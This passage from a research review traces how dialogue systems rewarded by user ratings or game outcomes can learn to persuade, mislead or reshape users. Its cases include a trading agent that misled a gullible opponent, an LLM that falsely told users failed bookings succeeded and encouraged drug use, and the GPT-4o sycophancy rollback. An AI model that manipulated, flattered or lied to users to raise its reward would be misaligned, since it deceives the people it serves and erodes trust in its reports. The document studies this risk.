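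In one conversation, the system pointed out camera B's 20x zoom, and the participant said that B sounded good. The system agreed that B was popular, then praised camera A's "extremely good performance" and reasonable price.

This is some evidence that framing changed people's choices, since the same people talked to every policy. But only thirteen people took part, and they were playing a role and spending no money. The researchers also counted every final choice of camera A as a success, without reporting how many people had preferred it from the start.

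The policy with framing persuaded real people more often than the simulation had predicted, but they were less satisfied with it than predicted.

Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues replaced the hidden human operator with software in *Evaluation of a Fully Automatic Cooperative Persuasive Dialogue System* (2015) and had people type to the system. They also rescaled the reward, because naturalness had varied too little to have much effect on training. Thirteen people, most of them new participants, tried the system, and the policy with framing again earned more reward than the ones without it.

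### A trading agent that learned to mislead

In *Learning non-cooperative dialogue behaviours*, Efstathiou and Lemon (2014) left the other party's satisfaction out of the reward. Their agent played Taikun, a two-player trading game they had invented. To win, the agent needed to collect four wheat and five rocks, and its opponent needed four wheat and five sheep. Each round, the game randomly changed both players' holdings without showing either player what the other had. The players then took turns proposing one-for-one swaps.

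The agent could propose a swap, do nothing, or say "I really need wheat", "I really need rock" or "I really need sheep". The opponent was a program that treated these statements as true. After the agent said it needed rock, the program became less likely to give up rock and more likely to give up wheat or sheep.

The agent received 1,000 points for a win, 500 for a draw and −100 for a loss. It got nothing for misleading its opponent as such. These were the results:

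| Agent and opponent | Agent won | Opponent won | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses at random | 32% | 66% | 2% |
| Agent can only trade | 49.5% | 45.6% | 4.9% |
| Agent can also make statements, and the opponent believes them | 59.2% | 39.8% | 1.1% |
| The same, but the opponent stops trading if it catches the agent | 53.2% | 45.2% | 1.7% |
| The same, but the opponent wins at once if it catches the agent | 36.1% | 61.2% | 2.7% |

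Manipulation raised the win rate of Efstathiou and Lemon's agent by 9.7 percentage points. The 15.47% gain they report is the increase in the agent's lead over its opponent.

The agent hardly ever lied to achieve this. In 20,000 test games, it falsely claimed to need sheep only 18 times and truthfully said it needed wheat or rock about 156,000 times. These true statements misled the opponent into giving away sheep, which the opponent needed to win. A rule against false statements would have prevented almost none of the manipulation.

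Another version of the agent did learn to lie, exploiting the same gullibility in a different way. In *Learning non-cooperative behaviour for dialogue agents*, Efstathiou and Lemon report that it often claimed to need sheep, and that its win rate rose from 49.2% to 55.6%.

### When the opponent could catch the agent

In the last two rows of the table, the opponent had a 1 in 10 chance of noticing the first manipulative statement. The chance rose with each further statement and reached 100% at the tenth.

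When the opponent stopped trading as a penalty, the agent still made about eight such statements per game, roughly as many as without a penalty. It won more often than an agent that could only trade, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Efstathiou's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Trading Dialogue Agents in Non-Cooperative Negotiations* (2016), gives a win rate of only 50.9% with this penalty. *Learning to manage risks in non-cooperative dialogues* (2014) reports that the agent won an additional 4.5% of games, but this figure matches the agent's lead over its opponent in the thesis, not the rise in its win rate.

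When being caught meant losing the game, the agent made only about one manipulative statement per game, nearly always the lie about sheep. It would have won more games by just trading. Efstathiou and Lemon expected it to improve with more training, since it had played 350,000 games instead of 1.5 million.

Efstathiou and Lemon programmed the opponent to be gullible, so these win rates don't measure how easily an agent could mislead people. Their reason for the opponent's behaviour was that withholding a resource a rival needs can be a good strategy. Efstathiou also reports in his thesis that manipulation worked against human players. He found that the agent could still mislead programs that looked for logical contradictions, though less easily.

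In *Learning non-cooperative dialogue policies to beat opponent models*, Efstathiou and Lemon (2015) gave the opponent a fuller model of the agent, so that every trade offer could affect the opponent's beliefs. According to the thesis, an agent that persuaded by repeating the truth performed about as well as one that deceived.

### Arguing until the other side gives way

Georgila and Traum (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning of Argumentation Dialogue Policies in Negotiation*, modelled a listener who changes position after enough arguments. In their scenario, a florist and a grocer share a shop and have to agree on its temperature. The florist wants it low to keep the flowers fresh, and the grocer wants it high so customers feel comfortable.

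Each argument for a low or medium temperature adds 1 to the simulated grocer's count, and each argument for a high one subtracts 4. When the count reaches 4, the grocer starts to support a medium temperature. The florist's policy receives 800 points for a low temperature, 400 for a medium one and −800 otherwise, and loses 10 points for every action by either side.

The policy learned to keep arguing until the grocer gave way. It averaged 399 points before the deduction for actions, out of a possible 400 with this grocer. A policy trained with a grocer who supported a medium temperature from the start usually failed to persuade the stubborn one, and averaged −611.

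Reinforcement learning did not always find the best way to persuade. A third, more generous grocer would have accepted a low temperature after four arguments, but the policy settled on a medium one. Georgila and Traum suspected that the penalty for each action made it stop arguing early. The penalty seems too small to explain this, because ten more actions would lose 100 points and a low temperature would gain 400. The policy may not have tried enough arguments in a row during training to learn that they worked.

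### What this means for systems rewarded with ratings

In all of these experiments, the system could influence the listener, and its reward depended on the result. In Taikun, the agent was not rewarded for manipulation itself, but it learned to manipulate because doing so helped it win. A reward based on user ratings could encourage manipulation in the same way.

The experiments don't show that any email reader or restaurant guide learned to manipulate callers, and those systems had few ways to do it. The trading agent also learned from 1.5 million games, each with a clear result. A telephone system that learned from a few hundred noisy ratings would be less able to detect a small effect.

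Persuading customers to choose camera A is different from getting them to rate the conversation more generously. Framing could do both if customers give higher ratings when they believe they have made a good choice. Hiraoka and colleagues did not test this.

### The case for systems that persuade

Hiraoka and colleagues call their system cooperative because the customer and the seller can both get what they want. Their example in the 2015 paper is a customer looking for a product they like and a system whose goal is to sell one, "ideally one with a higher profit margin". A good salesperson can point out something a customer has overlooked, and including satisfaction in the reward discourages pressure that people dislike.

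Customers gave their ratings before they could have used the camera, so the reward would not reflect any later regret. To support the claim that both sides benefit, the researchers would need to check the choice against the customer's requirements or ask customers again after they had used the camera. The designer also decides how to balance the two goals. Hiraoka and colleagues note that rewarding mainly the system's goal could produce a "selfish system".

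Efstathiou and Lemon defend non-cooperative agents by listing possible uses, including negotiation, video games, education, healthcare and the detection of illegal activity. Efstathiou argues in his thesis that deception is acceptable if its purpose is harmless, and can be virtuous if it serves a greater good. He also wants society to have better ways of detecting deception.

The defence works well for games, where players expect bluffing and have agreed to play. It is much weaker for healthcare, because patients rely on what they hear when making health decisions. Even a system built for a harmless purpose can learn a harmful policy. The trading agent's reward didn't account for harm, so it learned to say whatever helped it win.

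In *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?*, Guerini, Pianesi and Stock (2014) had people judge moral dilemmas about persuasive acts, such as lying or appealing to emotion for a good end, instead of starting from an ethical theory. In *Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems* (Stock, Guerini and Pianesi, 2016), they found that people's general dislike of persuasion by machines did not predict how they judged specific cases. A shop would therefore need to ask customers about the tactic it planned to use. Customers might accept a system that praises camera A, but object if they learned that it did so because camera A made the shop more money.

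## Whether the researchers saw the incentive to shape users

The researchers who built the camera seller rewarded it for changing customers' minds, so they knew that a policy could learn to do this. Many of the others also wrote about users changing, but usually as noise in the ratings, a benefit, or something simulated users should reproduce. They came close to saying that a reward could wrongly encourage a system to change its users, but didn't quite say it.

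### How researchers described users who change

Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, treated users' opinions as an unreliable signal. They wrote that when a system asks people whether it gave them everything they wanted, many will say "yes" just to be polite, and others will say "no" because they had "completely unrealistic expectations" of what it could do. This implies that users' expectations affect the reward, but Young and colleagues did not ask whether a system could alter those expectations.

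They suggested two remedies. One was a PARADISE-style formula based on measured features of the dialogue, which users can't raise directly by becoming more lenient. The other was to measure users' emotions. They thought that learning from real users would not work well until biometric technology could do this accurately. Measuring emotions would avoid the problem of users giving polite ratings, but it would also reward a system for soothing a caller without finding them a restaurant.

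Other researchers welcomed changes in users. The Let's Go teams, for example, primed callers on purpose. In *Co-adaptation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2012), Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues pointed out that people in conversation adapt to each other, and argued that this does much to make human dialogue natural. They proposed a framework in which a dialogue manager and a simulated user keep adapting to each other.

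Paek also saw a use for influencing users. His position paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems: Comparing Strengths and Weaknesses for Practical Deployment* (2006), considers users who suddenly become frustrated. He suggested that a system that concentrates on its next decision may be better prepared to "mollify and keep them engaged". He added that the reward could itself depend on frustration, if feasible. Calming someone down is often good service, but that system would be rewarded for it whether or not it then solved the problem.

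Paek also proposed adapting the reward to the type of user. An airline system might begin by penalising every turn, then reward longer conversations once the caller was clearly exploring holiday prices and not buying a ticket. But the system's questions can affect which type of user it is talking to. A caller who rang to book a flight to Denver might start browsing if the system mentioned cheap beach holidays, and the system would then get more reward by prolonging the conversation. He did not discuss this possibility.

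### Two learners in one conversation

Pietquin (2012) wrote in *Statistical User Simulation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* that real users change their behaviour depending on how well a system performs and what strategy it follows. He saw it as a problem that simulated users did not adapt in this way. He wanted them to pursue a goal of their own, with the system's help, instead of drawing replies from a table of probabilities.

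Building such a user requires knowing what people are trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates this from recordings by looking for a reward that would explain what people did. For example, if callers regularly accept an extra question to avoid a wrong booking, the estimated reward gives more weight to accuracy than to speed. Pietquin (2013), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for interactive systems*, applied the method to co-adaptation as well as to user simulation.

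Two learners can settle on habits that suit neither of them. Suppose the number of turns in a call depends on how the system asks and how the caller answers (the figures are invented):

| | Caller gives one detail | Caller gives every detail |
|---|---|---|
| System asks for one detail | 6 turns | 7 turns |
| System asks an open question | 8 turns | 4 turns |

If the system asks for one detail at a time and callers answer briefly, neither side can shorten the call by changing alone, though both would do better if they changed together. A designer who looked only at the logs might conclude that callers prefer to give short answers, when they had learned to do so from the system. Fromer's remarks about experienced ELVIS users raise a similar possibility.

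In *Human-Machine Dialogue as a Stochastic Game*, Barlier, Pérolat and colleagues (2015) modelled the user and the system as two players with separate rewards. In a stochastic game, the next state depends on what both players do. They trained the user and the system together, in simulation, on tasks where the two had different preferences but had to reach an agreement. The system learned the best strategy against "the best possible user".

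A separate reward for the user can show when the system gains at the user's expense. Training against a capable user also gives a system less practice at exploiting gullible users than training in the trading game, where the opponent believed whatever the agent said. But users in this kind of model change their behavior to get what they want. If what they want stays fixed, the model can't represent a system making them easier to please.

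### The incentive written down

Let *d* be the dialogue and *u* the state of the user, meaning what the user knows and expects and how strictly they judge. The rating depends on both, so we can write it as *f*(*d*, *u*). The user's state at the next turn depends partly on the system's action *a*:

P(*u*ₜ₊₁ | *u*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

A policy π that learns from ratings maximises their average:

J(π) = E[ *f*(*d*, *u*_T) | π ]

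Here *u*_T is the user's state at the end of the dialogue. Nothing in J requires the rating to rise through *d*. If the system replaces policy A with policy B, the change in the rating has two parts:

*f*(*d*_B, *u*_B) − *f*(*d*_A, *u*_A) = [ *f*(*d*_B, *u*_A) − *f*(*d*_A, *u*_A) ] + [ *f*(*d*_B, *u*_B) − *f*(*d*_B, *u*_A) ]

The first bracket is how much better or worse the new dialogue would seem to someone whose standards and expectations had not changed. The second is the effect of changing the user. We can apply this to the invented bus line from earlier, where satisfaction was experience minus expectation:

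| Change | Effect of the dialogue | Effect of the changed user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better recogniser | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Warning that the system often misunderstands | −0.1 | +1.5 | +1.4 |

The learning algorithm receives only the total, so it prefers the warning.

The split does not isolate every kind of shaping. When a caller learns to speak in a way the recogniser understands, the dialogue changes, and that change counts in the first bracket. If the reward is a fixed formula based on the log, the second bracket is zero, but the system can still increase its reward by changing how people speak.

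The early models already had room for most of this. Singh and colleagues defined the true state as the whole dialogue so far, so the probability of each reward could depend on everything the system had said, including a warning. The equations in the review by Young and colleagues include the probability that a user's goal changes after a system action. Young and colleagues noted that researchers could also add the user's emotional state. In practice, many designers assumed that the goal stayed constant during a call, which is reasonable when the caller is looking for a Chinese restaurant.

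### What a policy needs in order to exploit it

A policy can learn to raise its reward by changing users only if it has an action that changes them. A system has few such actions if it can only ask for the area, food type and price, and more if it can choose its greeting or how confident it sounds.

The change also has to come before the rating. A warning in the first turn can affect survey answers at the end of the call. If a prompt makes callers more lenient only a week later, the learning algorithm will credit the change to whatever the system does in the later call.

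Finally, users must respond to the action during training in a way that affects the reward. The music player's simulated user had no expectations that an announcement could lower. Real callers have expectations, as do some newer simulated users.

The system also needs enough data to detect the effect. In the bus example, detecting the 1.4-point gain would take about 32 calls with each greeting. By the same calculation, detecting a 0.2-point gain would take about 1,570 calls with each greeting.

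One early analysis came close to meeting all these conditions. Walker's ELVIS learned from a fitted formula, but in 1999 Singh and colleagues analysed 227 ELVIS calls using callers' total survey scores as the reward. The calls opened in different ways, and only the system-initiative opening explained what callers could say. Callers then answered survey questions about whether they had known what to say and whether ELVIS had worked as expected. System initiative had a higher value than mixed initiative in the analysis.

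This may well have been because system initiative worked better, since it also improved recognition. The total score can't distinguish that from the effect of callers having clearer expectations. The researchers analysed recorded calls and did not test a policy learned from the survey scores, so the system could not develop the tactic further.

### The cases side by side

The table lists how users could change in each main case and, in the fourth column, whether the learning process could favour that change.

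| Case | How users could change | Source of the score | Could learning favour the change? | Did the researchers discuss it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARADISE | Learn the commands, expect less | Callers' survey, then a formula | Nothing learned from the score in the 1997–98 tests | Yes, as growing expertise |
| ELVIS | Give short answers it understands | Formula, including callers' reports of success | Yes | Yes, as the purpose of system initiative |
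| NJFun | Learn to phrase requests | Record of the assigned task | Only if it also completed the task | Yes, as growing expertise |
| Music player | Work around a poor policy | Formula applied to simulated users | Not changes of opinion | Yes, as a difference from the simulation |
| Let's Go | Copy the system's words | Recognition and completed calls | Researchers mostly chose the words themselves | Yes, as the aim |
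| Cambridge restaurants | Believe that a failed call succeeded | Callers' own answers | Yes, but with few suitable actions | Yes, as noise in the reward |
| Interaction quality | Speak so that recognition improves | Program trained on expert ratings | Changes in speech, but not opinion | Adaptation yes, the incentive no |
| Contender | Accept automated help | Call log and the company's costs | Yes, within a call | Changes in the caller population, but not ones the system caused |
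| MUMS | Expect more or less of a feature | Users' questionnaires | Nothing learned from the score | Yes, as the subject of the experiment |
| Camera seller | Come to prefer camera A | Sale, predicted satisfaction and naturalness | Yes | Yes, as the aim |
| Trading agent | Believe misleading statements | Result of the game | Yes | Yes, as the aim |

The researchers in every row of the table knew that users could change. They wrote most openly about a policy learning to change users when they had designed the system to do so. In the Cambridge and Contender experiments, where a policy could have learned this unintentionally, they focused on unreliable answers and on changes in who was calling.

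Young and colleagues came closest to the general point when they warned that policy optimisation is "extremely good at exploiting inconsistent behaviour in a user simulator". They recommended testing a policy on a different simulator from the one used in training. Elsewhere in the same review, they wrote that real users' ratings depended on politeness and expectations. A policy that exploits inconsistencies in a simulated user could also exploit these influences on ratings, but Young and colleagues did not connect the two remarks.

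### Language models trained on users' approval

Language models can write any sentence, so they have far more ways to influence people than a system with twenty fixed actions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when such a model learns from users' approval. They mainly trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model, with other language models playing the users. The simulated users rated the conversations, and the researchers repeatedly trained the model towards the highly rated conversations and away from the badly rated ones.

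The model gave therapy-like support, advised people on what to do, and helped with bookings, among other roles. It reliably learned harmful ways to get good ratings. When a booking failed, it learned to tell the user that the booking had gone through. Cambridge callers had also reported false successes, but here the system caused the mistake by lying. In another conversation, it encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine.

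The researchers then made only some of the simulated users susceptible to such tactics. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them and treat them differently, while behaving properly with everyone else. A designer who read 50 random conversations would see one with a susceptible user on average, and would have about a 36% chance of seeing none.

Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations with another model helped in some settings. In others it backfired, and the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not detect the problem.

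This is strong evidence that the incentive can produce manipulation when a system has suitable actions and responsive users. It is much weaker evidence of how often real people would reward such behaviour, because the researchers wrote the descriptions that made some simulated users susceptible. They presented the experiments as a case study of the risk.

A few months later, in April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had included a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

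OpenAI's usual checks had missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy, and it decided to release the update. In an earlier post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

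OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account does not show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. Flattery does not necessarily shape users. People may give a compliment a thumbs-up because they already like compliments, in which case the model is exploiting an existing weakness in the ratings without changing users.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether sycophantic answers change users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. Training a system on those ratings would reward it for giving more such answers, but the experiments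 did not include such training.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a reply will get a "love" reaction from users. Training with this reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety increased love reactions by 28% in a live test, though the increase alone doesn't show whether users got better help. The researchers reported that the model could exploit the reward, so they had to balance it carefully against the others.

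Researchers were still training agents on satisfaction ratings in 2026, as in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*.

### Did the earlier researchers have reason to worry?

The researchers had little reason to worry about an incentive to shape users in the systems they built. Their policies chose among a few actions that a designer had approved. ELVIS and NJFun learned from only a few hundred calls each, and many other policies learned from simulated users. Young and colleagues reported that most statistical systems were trained to complete the task quickly, because success and dialogue length were usually the best predictors of satisfaction. Making a caller easier to please does not raise that reward unless the caller decides what counts as success.

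Speech recognition was also a much bigger problem. Young and colleagues put word error rates at 15% to 30% in many real environments, and the rate for Let's Go was far higher. With so many errors, teaching callers to give shorter answers could help them a great deal. A researcher with limited time had good reason to work on recognition before worrying about subtle changes in callers' standards.

Learned policies were rare outside the laboratory too. Paek thought in 2006 that reinforcement learning was probably not ready for commercial use, because developers needed to correct single odd replies when customers complained. With a learned policy, this could mean changing the reward or the states and retraining the whole policy. Developers' reluctance to use learned policies protected callers from learned manipulation, although that wasn't its purpose.

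But the researchers were also proposing methods for later systems, whose policies they expected to learn directly from the public. Some wanted rewards based on emotion. Both changes would have strengthened the incentive. This makes Paek's point about control concerning, since a developer who can't easily see why a policy chose an action may not notice that it has learned to lower callers' expectations.

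The Cambridge results gave the clearest reason to investigate, because callers falsely reported success more often with some policies than with others. Gašić and colleagues already had the objective results they needed to check whether training was raising that rate. They didn't check, which seems an oversight, though a small one because the restaurant guide had so few actions.

### Why silence in the papers proves little

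We can't conclude from these papers that nobody else noticed the incentive, because a search finds only published work that uses the terms searched for. Searching for "co-adaptation" turns up Chandramohan and Pietquin, but it would be easy to miss someone who described the same risk as a problem with questionnaires or dishonest sales scripts. Companies also had reasons not to publish what they knew about callers who gave up.

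Even a large sample can't rule out a few exceptions. If someone read 20 papers chosen at random and found no mention of the incentive, as many as one paper in seven could still discuss it, at the usual 95% confidence level. Papers found by following citations are not a random sample, so they support an even weaker conclusion. Length also limits what a paper can discuss. Pietquin, for example, made his case for adaptive users in a two-page position paper.

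An author may also leave out an idea because it seemed obvious or too remote to mention. Lemon worked on both the music player, whose simulated users had no opinions to change, and the trading agent, which learned to mislead its opponent. He therefore knew that a policy could learn to manipulate when manipulation raised its reward. The music player papers don't discuss that risk, but we can't tell from this whether he had considered it.
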